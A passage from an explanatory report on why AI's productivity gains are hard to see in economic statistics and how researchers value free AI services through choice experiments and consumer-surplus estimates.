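The word "potential" matters because saved time raises output only if workers use it to produce more. If they spend an hour saved on email on a longer lunch, measured output doesn't rise. Saving time on one task may also achieve little if the delay is elsewhere, as when warehouse robots already queue at the packing stations. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, gives this as one reason why gains in experiments may not appear in firms' results.

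Productivity gains in one industry can shrink again at the level of the whole economy. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) explains that when one industry becomes more efficient and its prices fall, workers and spending may shift to industries where productivity grows slowly. If software gets cheaper, for example, people may spend the savings on haircuts and nursing care.

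The main difficulty with embedded AI is finding the tasks it affects. A fraud model that checks every payment saves no hours that a worker could report, because nobody would have checked most of those payments by hand. A route planner saves fuel as well as labour, but a survey of working time leaves out the fuel. Researchers could add these savings to the formula, but they would need cost data from the firms that run the systems. They would also have to exclude savings that firms already had at the start of the period, to avoid counting old gains as new growth.

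### Productivity since 2022

According to Syverson, measured output per hour in the US grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, after the worst distortions of the pandemic had passed. If the faster rate continued for ten years, GDP per person would be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate.

The timing makes it doubtful that AI started this improvement. Syverson notes that AI investment was still small when the faster growth began, and that job changes and new business formation had already increased during the pandemic. In a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far" and that the faster growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects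 eventually.

The faster growth may not last, either. Musalem reports that labour productivity growth slowed to 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. His staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth. Quarterly figures are volatile, though, so two weak quarters don't prove that the improvement is over.

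Comparisons between sectors suggest a slightly larger role for AI. The Kansas City Fed found that productivity grew faster in industries where more firms reported using AI. But reported AI use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry added to the national pickup in productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than that of the information sector, which reports far more AI use. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grows faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, but that the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure sectors have stayed fairly consistent over time. The faster growth in the most exposed sectors is weak evidence of generative AI's effects because it appears to predate the technology.

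The information sector is the most promising case for an effect of AI on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than the overall economy's. This is consistent with the evidence that AI helps people write software, but also with a boom in AI sales, since the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues.

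Syverson compared sectors' AI use in 2025 with the change in their contributions to productivity growth and found a positive relationship too weak to rule out chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers report using AI.

Embedded AI might explain retail's productivity gains, because retailers rely on demand forecasting, warehouse software and delivery services that may all contain AI. If retailers are heavy users of AI, the sector would support the link between AI and productivity instead of weakening it. But researchers would need separate evidence of what retailers' software contains and when they got it, because reclassifying a sector as a heavy user on the basis of its productivity growth would be circular. By the Kansas City Fed's figures, retail was also one of the four largest contributors to productivity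 growth before the pandemic, so AI would have to explain why retail's contribution rose, not just why it was large.

### Could embedded AI be hiding the gains?

The Federal Reserve paper focuses on generative AI, so it leaves open the possibility that AI has already raised productivity a great deal through embedded systems that nobody counts. Uncounted use seriously distorts comparisons between reported users and non-users, but it has much less effect on whether gains show up in the national total.

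An economist who compares AI users with non-users may put the courier in the wrong group, but total factor productivity (TFP) includes savings such as its lower fuel bill even if nobody knows that AI caused them. So if hidden AI had greatly reduced firms' costs across the economy, TFP growth should have been high and its source hard to explain.

The gain can show up in a different part of the accounts, however. Suppose a learned traffic model saves the courier $40 of fuel a year, and the software maker then raises the price of its licence by $40. The courier's costs are unchanged and its measured TFP may not rise, while the software maker earns $40 more. Soto and colleagues note that AI's gains may also be misattributed between TFP and capital, and may be spread across the sectors that buy AI as an input. These shifts make it harder to tell which industry or kind of spending produced the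 gain, but they don't remove it from the economy's total output.

Timing weakens the objection further. In the earlier example, the true total of 2.54 percent is how much higher productivity is in an economy with AI than in one without it. If the AI spread evenly over ten years, it added only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year. If those years were the 2010s, the gain is already part of the 1.5 percent trend that economists compare with recent growth, and keeping the same systems running does not raise growth again.

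Embedded AI could still have contributed to the recent pickup if it spread or improved faster than before. Suppose it added 0.2 points a year in the 2010s. Its contribution would have had to rise to 0.9 points to explain the whole increase from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, but only to 0.27 points to explain a tenth of it. The smaller change is quite plausible and would be nearly impossible to detect.

The slow productivity growth of the 2010s weighs against very large hidden gains from embedded AI. Recommendation systems, fraud models and machine-learning forecasts spread widely in that decade, yet productivity grew only about half as fast as in the boom of 1995–2004. Growth may have been even slower without embedded AI, though nobody can observe what it would have been. But if embedded AI added a full percentage point a year, there would have to be some explanation for why the rest of the economy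 contributed only half a point.

Aggregate statistics miss some gains, mainly quality improvements that price indexes do not capture and reorganisation that firms record as a running cost. Such omissions can occur with any technology, including AI that everyone recognises as AI. A survey that identified every unrecognised AI user would correct the comparisons between firms, but the aggregate statistics would still miss these gains.

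## The value of free AI features to consumers

Productivity statistics leave out what people gain from free AI features. Suppose a free map app adds a learned traffic model that saves a driver ten minutes on her way to work. As with the free search engine's AI answers, GDP doesn't rise if advertisers pay the same as before.

The app is free because serving one more user costs almost nothing, not because it is worth little. Free services can also replace paid ones. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, note that many people now use Wikipedia instead of a printed encyclopedia and stream music instead of buying CDs. Recorded revenue can therefore fall even though people have more choice and better quality. The information sector's share of US GDP was 4 to 5 percent in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier. To measure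 what GDP leaves out, the three economists asked people how much money they would accept to give up a service.

### How a choice experiment works

Researchers ask each user a single question, such as whether they would give up their map app for a month for $10. They vary the sum at random, so similar people get different offers. The share of people who refuse each offer gives a demand curve.

In this invented example, researchers split 400 users into four groups of 100 and make each group a different offer.

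| Offer for one month without the app | Users who keep the app | Contribution to average value |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 80% | $4.50 |
| $10 | 60% | $3.50 |
| $20 | 30% | $4.50 |
| $40 | 10% | $4.00 |
| **Total** | | **$16.50** |

The last column is the area under the demand curve, assuming that everyone would keep the app if offered nothing. Between $10 and $20, for example, the share who keep the app falls from 60 to 30 percent, averaging 45 percent, and 45 percent of that $10 range is $4.50. The areas add up to the average value because a user who would need $15 to give up the app refuses every offer below $15, and so adds $15 to the total.

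If the app has a million users, their consumer surplus is $198 million a year ($16.50 × 12 × 1 million). The median user would give up the app for about $13 a month, less than the $16.50 average. The average also depends on the highest offer, $40, because the calculation uses that value for the 10 percent who refused it, although some of them might have refused $1,000.

The method also works for paid services. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that people who give up a subscription also save its price. If they take that saving into account, their answers already measure the value they get beyond what they pay.

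### Search, email and maps

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers first tested the method on Facebook with real money. They told users that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, paying only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, but the margins of error were too wide to show a real fall.

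A larger study used nearly 65,000 answers to hypothetical questions about giving up whole categories of service for a year. In 2017 the median American internet user wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and only $322 for social media. The researchers suggest that the values for search, email and maps are so high partly because many people need these services for their jobs.

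Another exercise in the same paper gives much lower values. People saw sets of possible losses, including pay cuts, and chose the best and worst in each set. On average, they rated a year without search engines as worse than earning $500 less but better than earning $1,000 less. The $17,530 figure is more than 17 times the top of that range. They placed a year without maps between pay cuts of $10 and $100.

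Values from the two methods were strongly correlated (0.91), so both rank services in largely the same order, but their dollar values differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the pay-cut exercise is closer to measuring what people would pay for a service, which is usually less than they would demand to give it up. One likely reason is that people's means limit what they can pay but not what they can demand. The estimated dollar value of search therefore depends heavily on which of these amounts researchers measure.

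### Estimates for generative AI

In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the value of generative AI to US users from the payment they would accept to give it up for a month. They multiplied the average, $98, by 12 months and about 82 million users. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, calculates that the total equals about 0.33 percent of US GDP. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis compares the total with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from these tools in 2024. Collis also reports that users' answers varied widely, with some 44 percent willing to give up generative AI for a month for $1 and 12 percent refusing $400.

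*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for sums between $1 and $500. On average, they valued a month's access at $124.50. With 115 million users, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since estimated the annual surplus at $183 billion as of July 2026. The average value fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from growth in the number of users.

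A small group of people accounts for much of the total. In March 2026 the median user wanted about $11, while 12 percent refused $500. If each of those who refused is counted at $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be higher, since some of them might have refused much larger sums.

The growth since the first survey is also uncertain. Collis dates the survey with the $98 average to the end of 2024, while the 2026 paper dates its $98 average to July 2025. The area under Collis's published demand curve, calculated as in the map example, is $98 if the calculation stops at his highest offer, $400. The 2026 calculation runs to $500. If the earlier one stopped at $400, the higher limit would explain about $12 of the $26.50 increase, because 12 percent of users would each count for $100 more.

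Some of this surplus may already be in GDP. Nearly half of the users in the March survey used generative AI for work. If a freelance designer refuses $500 to give up the tools because she would lose $600 of income without them, her answer partly reflects income that GDP counts. Adding the $172 billion to GDP would count such income twice.

### Separating the AI from the service

The values for search and maps cover the whole service, but AI's contribution is the difference between the service's value with the model and without it. The map app also includes street maps, satellite positioning and shops' opening hours. If the app would be worth $15.00 a month without its traffic model, the AI adds $1.50, or 9 percent of the $16.50. A survey about giving up the whole app can't measure that difference.

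The surveys of generative AI ask about AI, but their examples are mostly chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook generative AI in search results and customer service. People who give up chatbots for a month can still use ordinary search engines, which rank results with machine learning. The $172 billion therefore mainly measures the value chatbots add when embedded AI is already available, not the value of embedded AI itself.

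To isolate the traffic model's value, researchers could randomly give half of the app's users a version without it. After a month or two, they would offer both groups real money to give up their version. The difference between the average amounts the two groups required would be the value of the model. The trial period matters because people can't easily put a price on a feature they have never noticed. The groups would also have to be very large to detect a $1.50 difference when individual values range from almost nothing to hundreds of dollars.

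No published study seems to have done all of this. Netflix has compared versions of its recommender, but it measured viewing rather than what the recommendations were worth to viewers. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which studied the AI-written summaries that often appear above Google's search results. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries for a random group of 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space, while 396 people saw Google as usual.

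Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95 percent of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries did not measurably improve users' experience.

The summaries could still be worth something to users. People in the ordinary group each made about 98 searches in two weeks, and summaries appeared for roughly 42 percent of searches, or about 90 times a month. If each summary saved ten seconds, a user would save 15 minutes a month, worth $5 at $20 an hour. A benefit that small might not change anyone's rating on a five-point scale. A larger change did show up in the ratings, which fell by about a point for a third group whom the extension sent to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, even though many people in that group had dropped out.

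The experiment also left the machine learning behind Google's ordinary results in place. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, came closer to testing the value of ranking. They paid some Google users to switch to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and used their extension to reverse the order of Bing's results on each page for a random subset. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share was only 3.4 percentage points lower than without the reversal. The difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. This suggests that many people would accept worse ranking for little money. But the test didn't remove AI, since Bing still selected which results to show.

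Allcott and colleagues estimate from their experiment that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year. That is less than half a percent of the $17,530 that people wanted for giving up all search engines. The two figures are compatible because the first is for switching to a close substitute and the second is for going without search. Losing an AI feature is more like switching to a substitute, since people still have the rest of the service.

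### Valuing free services by cost or price

Coyle and Poquiz mention two alternatives to choice experiments. Statisticians could value a free service at what it costs to provide, or at the price of a similar paid service. If the map app costs $0.50 per user per month to run and a rival sells a similar app for $5, the first method gives a value of $0.50 and the second gives $5.

| Method | Value per user per month | Total for a million users per year | What it assumes |
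|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of provision | $0.50 | $6 million | The app is worth what it costs to run |
| Price of a paid equivalent | $5.00 | $60 million | Free users value the app at the rival's price |
| Choice experiment | $16.50 | $198 million | People would really accept the sums they say they would |

The cost method can separate AI from the rest of a service, because the app's maker may know how much computing its traffic model uses. But that cost is a poor measure of the benefit to users. If engineers halve the cost of running the model, its measured value falls by half, even though drivers get the same routes. The method would also assign a high value to a useless feature that needs a lot of computing.

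The price method is a better guide to what users gain, but most users of free services have chosen not to pay. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures showing about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service, equal to roughly 4 percent of its 400 million weekly users. Valuing the free version at the subscription price would assume that the other 96 percent value it as highly as subscribers value the paid one. The method also misses how much more than the price some people would demand to give up a service. In the map example, it values the app at $5 for every user, although 20 percent accepted $5 or less and 30 percent refused $20.

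To isolate AI with the price method, statisticians would need similar products sold with and without the AI feature. They might find such a pair for office software, but Google doesn't sell a version of its search engine without machine learning.

Both methods fit GDP accounting better than choice experiments do, because GDP already values most goods at their prices and many public services at their cost. Statisticians could use either one to add free services to household consumption without including consumer surplus.

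### Objections to the surplus estimates

The figures for generative AI come from hypothetical choices in which nobody had to give up anything, so they could be too low or too high. Collis reports that values for Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choice had real consequences. The same ratio would raise the $172 billion estimate to about $600 billion, but no comparable test shows that it applies to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the bias matters less for changes over time if it stays about the same between surveys. That helps researchers track the value of search, but not determine how much of its growth comes from AI.

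A service's value to one person can also depend on who else uses it. In a laboratory study of European students that used real payments, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only €0.18 to give up Skype. In interviews, students said they relied on WhatsApp to stay in touch with friends, family and classmates. If all these people moved to another messaging app together, each student would probably need far less compensation. Adding up individual answers can therefore overstate what people would lose if WhatsApp disappeared. It can also understate the value of a traffic model that learns from drivers' phones, because one driver can leave without making the model worse, but it may stop working if everyone leaves.

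People's answers also leave out most harm to others. In a later summary of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that when Google's AI summaries appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary links to other websites by 39.8 percent. Links inside the summaries received only about 8 percent of all clicks. A user who likes the summaries has no reason to subtract publishers' lost advertising income from her answer. She probably also wouldn't consider that the summaries may get worse if publishers respond by writing less. People may also overlook harm to themselves, such as the loss of privacy that Brookings includes among AI's uncounted harms.

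A more basic objection is that GDP was never meant to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who helped develop the US national accounts, wrote in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such a figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote him and agree that GDP measures production. They want statisticians to publish surplus estimates alongside GDP.

Their argument is weaker when they present the surplus as an overlooked contribution to the economy, which invites a comparison with GDP. GDP also leaves out the surplus from ordinary goods. In the pay-cut exercise, people rated a year without toilets at home as worse than earning $20,000 less, but GDP includes only what people spend on plumbing. Comparing AI's surplus with GDP therefore makes AI look more important than it would if compared with the surplus from everything else people use.

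The case for a separate measure is stronger when free services are growing quickly, because GDP growth is then a worse guide to changes in living standards. Brynjolfsson, Collis and others have proposed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the gains from new and free goods. By Collis's figures, including Facebook alone would have raised US GDP-B growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. GDP-B could include the growing value of search and maps in the same way, but it wouldn't show how much of that growth came from AI.
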